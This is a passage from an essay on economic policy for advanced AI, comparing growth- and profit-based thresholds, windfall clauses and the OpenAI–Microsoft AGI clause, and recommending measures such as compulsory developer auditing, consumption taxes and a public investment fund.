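Under a definition based on growth or profit, governments and companies are called on to act only once the money exists. If a government waits for a year of 30% growth and then takes another year at the same rate to pass a law, the economy will be 69% larger than at the start of the first year. A fixed-rate tax avoids this delay because its revenue rises with whatever it taxes. But a consumption tax might bring in little more than before in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, where output can grow rapidly while AI systems reinvest nearly all of it.

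A definition based on profit suits a contract better than a tax law. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits, which costs it nothing if they never come. If a company agreed to give away half of its annual profits above $500 billion and then earned $700 billion, it would pay out $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. A clause big enough to replace wages would need a much lower threshold, and companies would be far less willing to sign it. Any windfall clause also has to specify how to count profits, since a company that spends everything on new data centers may never report a windfall. OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned their AGI clause, which suggests that companies will eventually prefer fixed dates and caps to a threshold they have to argue about.

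### Measures that make sense under every definition

Some measures are worth taking whichever threshold comes first, because little would be lost if AI stalls. The most useful is probably to collect better information. The auditors that companies are about to hire could all answer the same few questions, such as how much of a developer's own work AI does without help, how far its best internal system is ahead of what it sells, and which other industries it is preparing to enter. The answers would be relevant to both HLMI and the tech company singularity. A government would have to make them compulsory for every developer that spends above a set amount, since a company with something to hide could decline to sign a voluntary accord.

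Countries can also prepare to collect more tax from consumption and less from wages, with rates that adjust automatically. A country with an ageing population needs this anyway, because fewer of its people earn wages. Income support should depend on what people earn, not on proof that a machine took their job, which is often impossible to get. A modest public investment fund is also worthwhile with or without large AI profits, provided it holds shares across the whole economy. It would gain from AI profits in any industry and still earn an ordinary return without them. Merger authorities could require large AI developers to report every sizeable acquisition, which would take very little work for either side.

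Heavy taxes on chips and robots don't belong on this list. They would make sense if AI capital absorbed most of the economy's output, but if AI turns out to be only a very useful tool, they would raise costs for everyone who uses it.
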